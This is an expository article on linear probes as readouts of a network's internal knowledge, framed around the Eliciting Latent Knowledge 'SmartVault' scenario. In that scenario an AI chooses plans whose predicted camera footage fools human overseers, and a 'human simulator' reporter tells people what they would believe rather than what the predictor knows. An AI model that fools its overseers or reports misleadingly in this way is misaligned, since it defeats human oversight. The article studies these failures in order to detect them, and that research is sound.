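# Restricting knowledge readouts to linear probes

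## What are linear probes, and when does a probe infer instead of report?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal state to find out what the network has represented about its input. The network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In a language model, each layer usually produces one such vector per token (a word or piece of a word). An activation may have thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate seldom has an obvious meaning. A probe uses the whole vector to answer a specific question, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true.

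*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes it with two functions. The network f maps an input x to an output, producing an activation f_l(x) at layer l. The probe g maps that activation to some property z. Researchers train g on examples with known z and leave f unchanged. Belinkov traces the practice to 2015 work on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. It is less clear what a good score proves. Some researchers have taken it to show that the representation is of high quality, others that the information in it is readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. The score depends on both f and g, and g may have computed part of z itself.

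### The predictor and the reporter

This division of labour matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The trained network that makes these predictions is called the predictor.

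Some sequences lead to a video that looks fine even though the diamond is gone, for example because a thief has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. A person watching the predicted video cannot tell that the diamond is missing. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor had to take the tampering into account somewhere between its input and its output. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, a model that answers questions about the world ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?") from the predictor's activations. In their sketch, the reporter is a second output "head" on the same network. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening, but outputs an answer instead of a video.

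The problem comes from the training data. People can label only situations they understand, and at least two very different reporters do perfectly well on those.

The direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every position (x, y, z), while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond among the positions and picks the description that fits. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. People reach the right conclusions on the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers there and the labels cannot distinguish them. If a thief tampers in a way that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while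 the human simulator answers that it is safe. With a human simulator, the search for good-looking plans would again favour plans that fool the camera.

### Linear probes and MLP probes

Probes are reporters of a very simple kind. For an activation h, a linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, w·h is the sum of those coordinates, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no question, a positive score counts as yes. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe divides that space in two with a flat surface perpendicular to w.

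To train the probe, researchers run the network on inputs whose labels they know, store the activation at one layer for each input, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Then they test the probe on inputs it wasn't trained on. If it succeeds, the property is linearly decodable at that layer.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) usually gets credit for the method, though several groups working on language had much the same idea at about the same time. Alain and Bengio attached probes to successive layers of image classifiers. Because their question had many possible answers, they used softmax(Wh + b), where W has a row of weights for each class and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network, and compared the probes to thermometers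 that measure the temperature at many places at once. The fitting problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a false optimum, and a poor result is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting.

In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they list, rarely rising from one layer to the next. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer before it, but the network changes the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of raw computer data that contains even more information than the photograph. Only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape. On this view, a linear probe measures how far the network has already brought the information into a convenient form, so a probe that could do the conversion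 itself would spoil the measurement.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has one or more hidden layers of nonlinear units between the activation and the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) write the version with one hidden layer as softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), leaving out the constants. W₁ forms weighted sums of the coordinates, g replaces every negative sum with zero (called ReLU), and W₂ forms weighted sums of the results. The ReLU lets a hidden unit output zero until several coordinates together pass some level, so the probe can respond to combinations of coordinates. Without it, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear.

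Researchers often train linear and nonlinear probes on the same layer and compare them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, compares a linear probe with an MLP probe that has 128 hidden units. If the MLP probe did clearly better, the study would take this as a sign that a linear direction does not capture the whole signal. But the MLP probe could also do better by computing something that the layer did not already represent.

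### Probe-side inference

Probe-side inference happens when the reporter works out an answer that the predictor has not worked out itself. A photocopy of a detective novel contains everything a sharp reader needs to name the murderer, even though the photocopier has not solved the case. Hewitt and Liang likewise point out that if a network's activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

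A small chemistry experiment illustrates how much a strong probe can rebuild. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studies atomistic models, which are networks that process arrangements of atoms. The researchers subtracted from the networks' activations everything that a linear fit could predict from chemical composition, then tried to recover the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe failed, with an R² of about −0.003 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean). Gradient boosted trees, a powerful nonlinear method, reached between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same data by combining nonlinear functions of the composition that the subtraction had left behind. The gap between these scores reflects the power of the trees. It isn't evidence that the networks lacked the composition, because the researchers had removed the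 linear part themselves.

A weaker probe can settle questions that a stronger one would blur. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, studied a network that reads arithmetic expressions word by word and gives their value. They wanted to know how it does the sum. Take "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", at the moment when the network has just read "three". A network that solves each bracket separately should hold −1 at this point, the value of the inner bracket. A network that keeps a running total should hold 6. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the intermediate values of both methods. Over 5,000 long expressions the probe's output correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at only 0.52 with the bracket values, and they concluded that the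 network roughly follows the running-total method. Had the probe been able to do arithmetic, it might have produced both series from the numbers and signs alone, and the comparison would have been worthless. (The low figure is less conclusive than the high one. A network that held the bracket values in some nonlinear form could also have produced it.)

When a probe infers an answer, the danger for a scientist is a false belief about the network, because the answer is not evidence of what the predictor knew. In the SmartVault, the answer itself may also be wrong. A reporter that infers has only the information it picks up and the rules it learned from its training labels, and these can fall short of the predictor's own. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts computer memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that humans do not understand. The predictor models the attack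 correctly, and its activations reflect the tampering. A reporter that follows human reasoning has no rule for such a case and answers that all is well. Testing would not reveal the error, because the people who write the test questions do not understand the attack either.

It can be hard to tell whether a predictor has worked something out. Jet streams appear in the behaviour of a climate model even if none of its variables stands for a jet stream, and a classifier with the right background knowledge could find them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this example to present a sceptic's argument that decoding something from a model does not show that the model understands it. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but one informal sign they give is that some feature of the network's computation reliably correlates with the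 fact, and the network does better at its own task because of that correlation.

### Two locks

For example, suppose the SmartVault has a front lock and a back lock, and the predictor's activation at some layer holds just two bits. The bit a is 1 if the front lock is open, and b is 1 if the back lock is open (from here on, b is no longer the constant in the probe's formula). A guard might ask whether any lock is open, which is a OR b, or whether the locks are in different states, which is a XOR b. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

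| Front lock (a) | Back lock (b) | Any open? (a OR b) | Different? (a XOR b) | a + b − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | 1.5 |

The last column is the score of a linear probe with both weights equal to 1 and a constant of −0.5. The score is positive exactly when at least one lock is open, so this probe answers the OR question without error. No linear probe can answer the XOR question in all four cases, because weights that make the score positive when either lock alone is open make it even higher when both are open. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, since ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows, which matches the XOR column.

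Suppose the network stored only a and b, and nothing in its later layers depends on whether at least one lock is open or on whether the two differ. Then the MLP probe computed a XOR b in its own hidden layer. A restriction to linear probes should prevent this, and here it does. But the linear probe also computed the answer to the OR question, by adding the two stored values and applying a threshold. That step can't be dismissed as trivial just because anyone who knows the state of both locks knows whether at least one is open, since they would also know whether the two differ.

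A modified network could compute a XOR b itself, store the result in a third coordinate, and use that coordinate to trigger an alarm. A linear probe could then read a XOR b by putting all its weight on the third coordinate. In this case the probe reports, because the network has already computed the result and uses it.

If linearity marks the boundary between reporting and inferring, two things must hold. The first is that whenever a linear probe succeeds, the predictor has computed the answer and the probe is only reporting it. Much current practice assumes this. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe the standard procedure as training a linear probe and declaring the property "represented" if the accuracy is high, and they consider this test too permissive. The OR probe is another reason to doubt the assumption.

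For the restriction to work, some linear probe must also be able to find any answer the predictor has worked out. Otherwise the restriction excludes honest reporters along with the others. For instance, a network might record "yes" as either +1 or −1 and "no" as 0, and leave a later layer to drop the sign. The network would contain the answer and use it, but no single threshold separates 0 from the values on both sides of it. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, apparently without linear probes in mind. They write that a direct translator might check whether there is a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's model are equal. If each node holds one bit, that test is the negation of XOR, which a linear probe that saw only those two bits could not compute.

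## Why limit the reporter to linear maps?

Researchers usually justify linear probes by saying that a stronger probe might do the task itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), which studies whether language models keep track of direction as a viewpoint turns, avoids MLP probes for this reason. In preliminary experiments, MLP probes had scored higher but supported the same conclusions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did better than LLaMA2-7B, and its scores still rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. This agreement can't show that either probe was only reading out what the model had computed, because a probe that does part of the task itself may raise scores by about the same amount for every model and layer.

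Someone can accept the restriction without believing that networks store everything they know linearly. That belief is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hypothesis from the use of linearity as a precaution. Its example of the precaution is a 2019 study in which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning recovered the distances between words in a sentence's parse tree. They used a linear probe so that it would not learn to parse sentences by itself.

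### The information in an activation

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an extreme case of a powerful probe. Some captioning systems train a language model to write captions from the activations of an image network, which is left unchanged. One could regard the entire language model as a probe of the image network. Its captions would be a poor guide to what the image network had computed, because the language model contributes so much to them.

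Yet one influential paper recommends the strongest probe available. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the common description of probing as finding out how much information an activation contains about some property. They make this precise with mutual information. Let T be the answer to the question, S the text and R the activations that the network computes from the text. The entropy H(T) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is beforehand, and H(T | R) measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. The mutual information is the difference:

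I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it contains about something else. The network computes R from S alone, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). If the activations are lossless, meaning that two different texts never produce the same activations, then some function turns the activations back into the text. The inequality then applies in the other direction too, so I(T; S) can't exceed I(T; R), and the two quantities must be equal.

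Pimentel and colleagues consider losslessness a mild assumption. There are only countably many possible sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences would almost never have exactly the same vector. This argument ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If they are right, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would hold for an untrained network that happened to be lossless. In the SmartVault, a lossless predictor's activations would contain the diamond's location if and only if its input did.

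Pimentel and colleagues base their advice on probes on how mutual information is estimated. A probe assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its cross-entropy is the average negative log probability, in bits, that it assigns to the correct answer. This is never lower than H(T | R). The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, and a probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. On their view, a linear probe that does worse than an MLP probe just gives a looser bound on the same information. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

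Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this definition leaves something out. They trained deep MLP probes in eleven languages on BERT and on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT left less uncertainty about parts of speech than fastText in only five of the languages. In English, uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits per word to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Basque, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. In theory, BERT cannot do worse than fastText, because lossless activations identify the word and so contain all the information in its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to finite training data. Even a strong probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to learn from examples.

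Defenders of simple probes say they want to measure this too. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network can make a fact easier to extract, and they recommend that future work pursue this. They add that a probe's number of layers is a poor measure of ease, since an MLP with a single, wide enough hidden layer can approximate practically any function.

In a reply, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange the same quantities to defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task:

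cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL divergence

A probe can score well because the activations contain a lot of information about the answer, or because the probe has come close to the true probabilities. If every layer of a network is lossless, I(T; R) and H(T) are the same at every layer, so any difference in score between layers must come from the KL term. Alain and Bengio found that probes improved steadily from layer to layer, and attributed this to the network. In Pimentel and colleagues' terms, the same improvement would be a shrinking estimation error. But the KL term doesn't separate the network's contribution from the probe's, because it is small if the network has put the answer into a convenient form and also if the probe is powerful enough to cope with an inconvenient one.

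Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argue in *Probing artificial neural networks*, by comparison with neuroscience, that how powerful a probe should be depends on the goal of the research. Learning how much an activation could reveal to an ideal reader requires the strongest probe. Learning what a predictor has worked out requires a limited one, because a strong probe could work out the answer itself, as a reader could solve the case from a photocopy of a detective novel. The information argument gives no reason to prefer linear functions to any other limited class.

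### Memorising random labels

A more specific reason is that linear probes memorise less than nonlinear ones. Hewitt and Liang tested this in 2019 with ELMo, a language model that turns each word into a vector influenced by the rest of the sentence. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also invented a control task that has the same inputs and the same set of labels, but that a probe can learn only by memorising.

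They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. For instance, every occurrence of "dog" might get the label for a past-tense verb, and every occurrence of "ran" the label for an adjective. ELMo could not have learned these labels, because they were random and had no connection with its training. To do well, a probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember its label. Even a probe with a perfect memory can only guess the labels of words that never appeared in its training sentences.

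The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity. A high selectivity means that the probe does well on the real labels but can't easily learn arbitrary ones. These are some of Hewitt and Liang's results for the first of ELMo's two context-dependent layers:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
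| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 intermediate sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally good at labeling parts of speech. But the large MLP probe learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The gap between real and random labels is much larger for the linear probe, and researchers often use this comparison to justify linear probes.

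But 71.2% is a high score on random labels, far above what guessing among 45 labels would achieve, and ELMo had learned nothing about those labels. Its vectors identify the words, so the linear probe could learn weights that map them to an arbitrary list of labels. Hewitt and Liang note that linear probes can memorise a significant amount. Restricting a reporter to linear maps reduces what it can learn by itself, but it can still learn a good deal.

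Memorisation may well have contributed to the 97.2% too. Many English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises a word can often remember its usual label. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this when they moved to ELMo's second context-dependent layer. The linear probe's accuracy fell slightly, to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose to 31.4. They suggest that accuracy is higher on the first layer because that layer is closer to the original word vectors and makes words easier to identify, not because it represents parts of speech better. When they replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network on top of the same word vectors, a linear probe still got 96.3% of the real labels right.

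Selectivity also has limits. It measures only what a probe could memorise, which may differ from what the probe did on the real task. The linear probe in the two-lock example computed whether any lock was open without memorising anything. A human simulator wouldn't need to memorise cases either, because it follows general rules.

Hewitt and Liang found one pattern of errors that looks like the probe doing its own inference. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the correct label was the singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesize that the MLP probe picked up one sign that the word was plural and another that it was a proper noun, and combined the two itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a probe that makes fewer mistakes overall is less likely to mislead. That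 may settle which probe labels words better, but a probe can label a word correctly by combining clues that ELMo had left separate.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation at all, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. They add that the control task removes the role of context, an important feature of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Their own control keeps the labels and changes the activations, for example by replacing each BERT vector with the fastText vector of the same word.

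Zhu and Rudzicz showed mathematically that the two controls have almost the same sources of error if both are measured in cross-entropy. Their experiments are less convincing, because the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16 over more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion was no better. The correlations are still weak in absolute terms, and a researcher could easily choose a different "best" probe by switching controls.

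On harder tasks, the restriction lowers accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. For this task they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying coordinates of one vector by coordinates of the other and taking a weighted sum. The bilinear probe was 89.0% accurate, compared with 92.3% for an MLP probe with one hidden layer and 93.9% for one with two. Its selectivity was only 6.6, but that of the one-layer MLP probe was even lower, at −0.7, so the MLP was slightly more accurate on the random version of the task than on the real one. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, the most accurate was an MLP. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that an MLP probe is sometimes the right choice.

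Another way to limit a probe is to shrink its hidden layer. In the last row of the part-of-speech table, going from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered the MLP probe's accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Stronger penalties on large weights also improved selectivity, as did fewer training examples on the part-of-speech task. Researchers can thus restrict memorisation directly, and measures of a probe's effort develop this idea. Linear probes were still the most selective on parts of speech, and they needed no search for the right settings.

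### How the network reads its own activations

Another reason to use a linear probe is that the network's own components read activations through linear maps. If a later component can only use what a linear map can extract, a more powerful probe would find information that the network can't use.

The case for linear probes is clearest at the last layer. A classifier usually computes a weighted sum of its final activation for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. The earlier layers therefore have to make the classes linearly separable, as Davies and Khakzar explain. A linear probe on the final layer has the same form as the component that uses that layer's output.

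*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends the argument to the inside of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and each layer adds its output to these vectors. Attention, which moves information from one token to another, applies a matrix to the vectors it takes information from. At the end, another matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

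Suppose that one of these matrices, W, reads an activation h, and that some weighted sum of the outputs, with weights φ, gives the value of a feature. For example, the feature might be whether the text is about France. Then

φ·(Wh) = w·h, where w = Wᵀφ

The vector w depends on the matrix and the feature, but not on the sentence. If two sentences give the feature the same value, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. So the same direction must read the feature from both "I went to Paris" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues think this explains why linear probes and related methods succeed so often.

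The derivation assumes that some linear map can recover the feature, which Saurez and colleagues make part of their definition of a "communicable" feature. It follows that one fixed direction works in every context, but not that a network puts every fact it uses into this form.

Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, and gave it an MLP in place of the usual linear output. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded. They conclude that a network has to use directions when a linear component reads its activations, but not when a nonlinear one does.

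Ordinary transformers contain nonlinear readers too. Most layers include an MLP block, which has the same form as an MLP probe with one hidden layer. Take the earlier example of a network that records "yes" as +1 or −1 and "no" as 0. If x is the coordinate with this record, one hidden unit of the next block can read it with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of −1. The block then adds the results:

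ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", whichever sign the network used. Both reads are linear, but the block recovers an answer that no linear probe can get from that coordinate. The block may then write the result back in a simpler form that a linear probe would find one layer later, or it may mix the result straight into some other quantity and never store it separately. Attention also has a nonlinear step, which selects the tokens to draw on, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used only in that step may not have fixed directions.

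The experimental results don't fit the last-layer argument very well either. Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical results on linear structure in language models apply only to the layer just before the output. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, for example, linear probes for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The examples of nonlinear structure that Lee and colleagues collected come most often from the last layer, where the theory gives the least reason to expect them. They list the discrepancy as an open problem.

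If a probe should resemble the part of the network that uses the activations, the right probe may differ from place to place. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) recommends a linear probe for a final layer with a linear output, but a probe shaped like an attention head for an attention head. Such a head applies a separate linear map to each of two tokens and uses the dot product of the results to decide how strongly the tokens are connected. The researchers trained a probe of this form from scratch to recover the grammatical tree of English sentences. It extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits from BERT's activations, while a more restricted version that used the same map for both tokens extracted only 23.

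This result shows what an attention head could do with the activations. But when Pimentel and colleagues looked at BERT's actual attention heads, no single head produced connections that closely resembled grammatical trees, though several heads might do so together. A probe with the same form as a component can show that the component could extract the information, but not that the component uses it.

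A more abstract argument from the linear output layer doesn't single out linear probes either. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two networks that give identical scores on every input. Under some technical conditions, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's final activations into the other's. They argue that because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, a class of probes should be able to read the same things after such a change. They also require the class to be simple, meaning that a finite number of coefficients describes every probe in it and that sums and multiples of its probes are also in it.

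They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. Linear probes are the polynomials of degree at most 1, but a limit of degree 2 would also meet both requirements. A probe of degree 2 can compute a + b − 2ab, which for two bits is a XOR b. So the principle permits a probe that itself computes whether the two locks differ.

### Questions too hard for the probe

Another argument compares how much computation an answer requires with how much a probe can do. Suppose researchers give a network a number n, the product of two large secret primes p and q, where p is the smaller, and train a linear probe to find the remainder when p is divided by 3. Since p is a large prime, this remainder is either 1 or 2. The remainder of n doesn't determine which. If n leaves a remainder of 1, for example, p and q could both leave 1 or both leave 2.

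No publicly known method for finding this remainder on an ordinary computer is much easier than factoring n, which would take an impractical amount of computation when n has many hundreds of digits. A linear probe on an activation with 4,000 coordinates performs 4,000 multiplications and about as many additions. If it reliably gives the right remainder, the network must have done almost all the computation. The network might have represented the remainder itself, or it might have found p, q, or something else from which the remainder is easy to compute.

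This is a strong argument where it applies, but it requires a careful test. A linear probe with 4,000 coordinates can usually fit any labels on 4,000 training examples, so success on the training numbers would prove nothing. The test numbers must be new, and they shouldn't share prime factors with the training numbers, because the network or the probe might have learned to recognise those factors. Both remainders should be equally common, or the probe could score well by always giving the more frequent one.

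Even then, the argument depends on the probe doing little computation relative to the problem, rather than on its being linear. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units would perform about four million multiplications on the same activation, which is still far too few to factor a number of this size. If it succeeded on new numbers, we could attribute the factoring to the network just as clearly as with a linear probe.

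The comparison quickly becomes less convincing as problems get smaller. Suppose the network has to solve a knapsack problem with ten items, each with a weight and a value, by choosing the selection with the greatest total value that doesn't exceed a weight limit. The knapsack problem is hard in general, but ten items allow only 1,024 selections, and checking them all takes roughly 20,000 additions. A linear probe that reads 4,000 coordinates and gives a separate yes or no for each item performs 40,000 multiplications. By this count the probe does enough arithmetic to solve the problem. If it can't, the reason must be the form of its calculation. It only takes weighted sums and compares them with a threshold, whereas a search has to compare many selections with one another.

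Most factual questions require even less calculation. Answering whether Paris is the capital of France only requires having learned the fact, and a probe might learn it from its training labels or pick up a property that correlates with truth, such as how familiar a statement sounds. The two-lock questions take a single step once the state of each lock is known. For questions like these, a correct answer on a new example doesn't show that the predictor did any substantial calculation.

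Some of the questions that matter in the SmartVault might be too hard for a small probe to work out by itself. Predicting an attack that exploits the physics of transistors, for example, could take a long simulation that no small probe could run. With factoring, researchers can create as many test cases as they like by choosing the primes p and q first, and anyone who knows the primes can multiply them to confirm the answer. But researchers can't create test cases or confirm answers this way for an attack that no person understands.

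## What can a linear map work out by itself?

The OR probe in the two-lock example computed its answer by adding two stored values and applying a threshold. With more values, the same operation can weigh evidence or predict where a moving object will be. But it cannot answer some very simple questions, and these failures may make the restriction to linear probes look safer than it is.

### Why no linear probe can compute XOR

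Suppose a linear probe could tell from a and b whether the two locks are in different states. It would have weights u and v and a constant c, and its score ua + vb + c would be positive in exactly the two cases where one lock is open. This gives four conditions:

- both closed: c ≤ 0
- only the front open: u + c > 0
- only the back open: v + c > 0
- both open: u + v + c ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for the two cases with one open lock gives u + v + 2c > 0. Adding the conditions for "both closed" and "both open" gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no amount of training data can produce such a probe.

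*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) gives a proof of this kind for the opposite question, whether two bits are equal. It appeared two years before *Perceptrons*, their classic book on what thresholds on weighted sums can do. The paper measures the difficulty of a yes-or-no question about a set of bits by its order, which is the smallest k such that a threshold on a weighted sum can answer the question when each term depends on at most k bits. If each coordinate of an activation holds one bit, a linear probe can answer every question of order 1 and none of higher order.

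AND and OR have order 1, as does any question of the form "Are at least M of these bits 1?", such as a majority vote. With 101 bits, for example, a probe with all weights equal to 1 and a constant of −50.5 gives a positive score exactly when most of the bits are 1. But "Are exactly M of these bits 1?" has order 2, and for two bits and M = 1 this is XOR. "Is the number of 1s odd?" has the highest possible order, because at least one term has to depend on all the bits.

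Even when linear probes can answer two questions separately, a single linear probe can't always answer whether both are true. Suppose the vault has three large groups of sensors, A, B and C. One linear probe can detect whether more sensors have gone off in A than in C, and another can detect whether more have gone off in B than in C. Minsky and Papert show that the order of the combined question grows without limit as the groups get larger. A guard could combine the outputs of the two probes, but no single linear probe could do the same.

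### Weighing clues

Researchers often train yes-or-no linear probes by logistic regression, which treats the score as the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score s means a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Treating scores as log-odds makes a linear probe well suited to applying Bayes' rule, which revises a probability based on new evidence.

According to Bayes' rule, a clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the answer is yes than if it is no. Several clues multiply the odds by all their ratios, provided that they are conditionally independent. This means that for someone who already knew the answer, learning one clue would give no information about the others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

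log-odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

If each coordinate is 1 when its clue has appeared and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is a linear probe. Its constant is the log prior odds, and its weights are the log likelihood ratios.

For example, suppose we want to know whether a SmartVault guard works for thieves. One guard in ten does, so the prior odds are 1:9. In the predicted video, the guard arrives on a day off, carries a large bag and stands with their back to the camera. Suppose these clues are 4, 3 and 6 times as likely for a guard who works for thieves as for an honest one.

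| Term | Odds or ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1:9 | −2.20 |
| Arrives on a day off | 4 | 1.39 |
| Carries a large bag | 3 | 1.10 |
| Back to the camera | 6 | 1.79 |
| Total | 8:1 | 2.08 |

The odds are now 8:1, a probability of 0.89. No single clue would have been enough, since even the strongest one alone gives odds of 6:9, which leaves the guard more likely to be honest.

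The predictor has to represent each of these clues to predict the video correctly, since all of them affect the picture. But if the video ends before any theft would take place, its content may not depend on whom the guard works for, and the predictor may never have combined the clues. The probe would then have combined them itself, using likelihood ratios that it learned from its training labels and that the predictor may not contain in any form.

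If nobody has looked for a clue, its coordinate stays at 0 and adds nothing to the score. But if someone has looked for the clue and not found it, its absence is also evidence. Suppose 80% of the guards who work for thieves come in on a day off, and 20% of the honest ones do. The likelihood ratio is 4 if a guard comes in and 1/4 if he doesn't. If 0 means "looked for and absent", a linear probe can account for this by doubling the clue's weight to 2.77 and lowering the constant by 1.39. It needs a second coordinate to distinguish an absent clue from one that nobody has checked.

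Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of *Perceptrons*, derive the same formula and compare its terms to "weights on a balance scale". If the clues are independent in the required sense, no method that uses only the probability of each clue under each answer makes fewer errors than this formula. They found it astounding that a linear formula could achieve this. The clues can also be measurements instead of yes-or-no facts. Mitchell (2010) shows that the logistic regression formula has exactly the form that Bayes' rule gives for certain independent, normally distributed measurements. A probe could therefore use the size of the bag as a clue, as well as its presence.

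Minsky and Papert call independence "a most stringent condition" and give an extreme example in which it fails. One clue is the toss of a fair coin. The other matches the coin if the answer is yes and is its opposite if the answer is no. Either clue alone gives no information about the answer, but together they determine it. Finding the answer means checking whether two bits are equal, which a linear probe can't do.

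Most clues don't overlap this badly, and training can correct for some of the overlap. If two cameras always record the same bag, adding 1.10 for each would count the evidence twice, but a trained probe can divide the 1.10 between them.

If people can judge guards only by what they see in a video, a linear probe that has learned to weigh the visible clues is a small human simulator. It would be accurate on ordinary cases, including new ones. But if the thieves learned to avoid all three clues, the probe would assign a low probability to the guard working for them, even if the predictor had represented the plot elsewhere in its activations.

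There is some evidence that real probes combine clues in this way. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces linear probes for toxicity, sentiment and truth to many features of the wording. However, in *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes of a language model beat word-count classifiers on questions with deliberately misleading wording.

### Extrapolating and solving equations

Suppose a network predicts a video of a moving cart, and its activation stores the cart's position, 3 m along a track, and its velocity, 2 m/s. A linear probe with weights 1 and 10 gives the position in ten seconds:

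1 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 23 m

If the network predicts only a hundredth of a second ahead, it needs the cart's position and velocity but doesn't need to compute where the cart will be in ten seconds. The probe can compute this without simulating the motion, even if the velocity isn't stored. If the activation contains the present position, 3 m, and the position one second ago, 1 m, then the weights 11 and −10 give 11 × 3 − 10 × 1 = 23 m.

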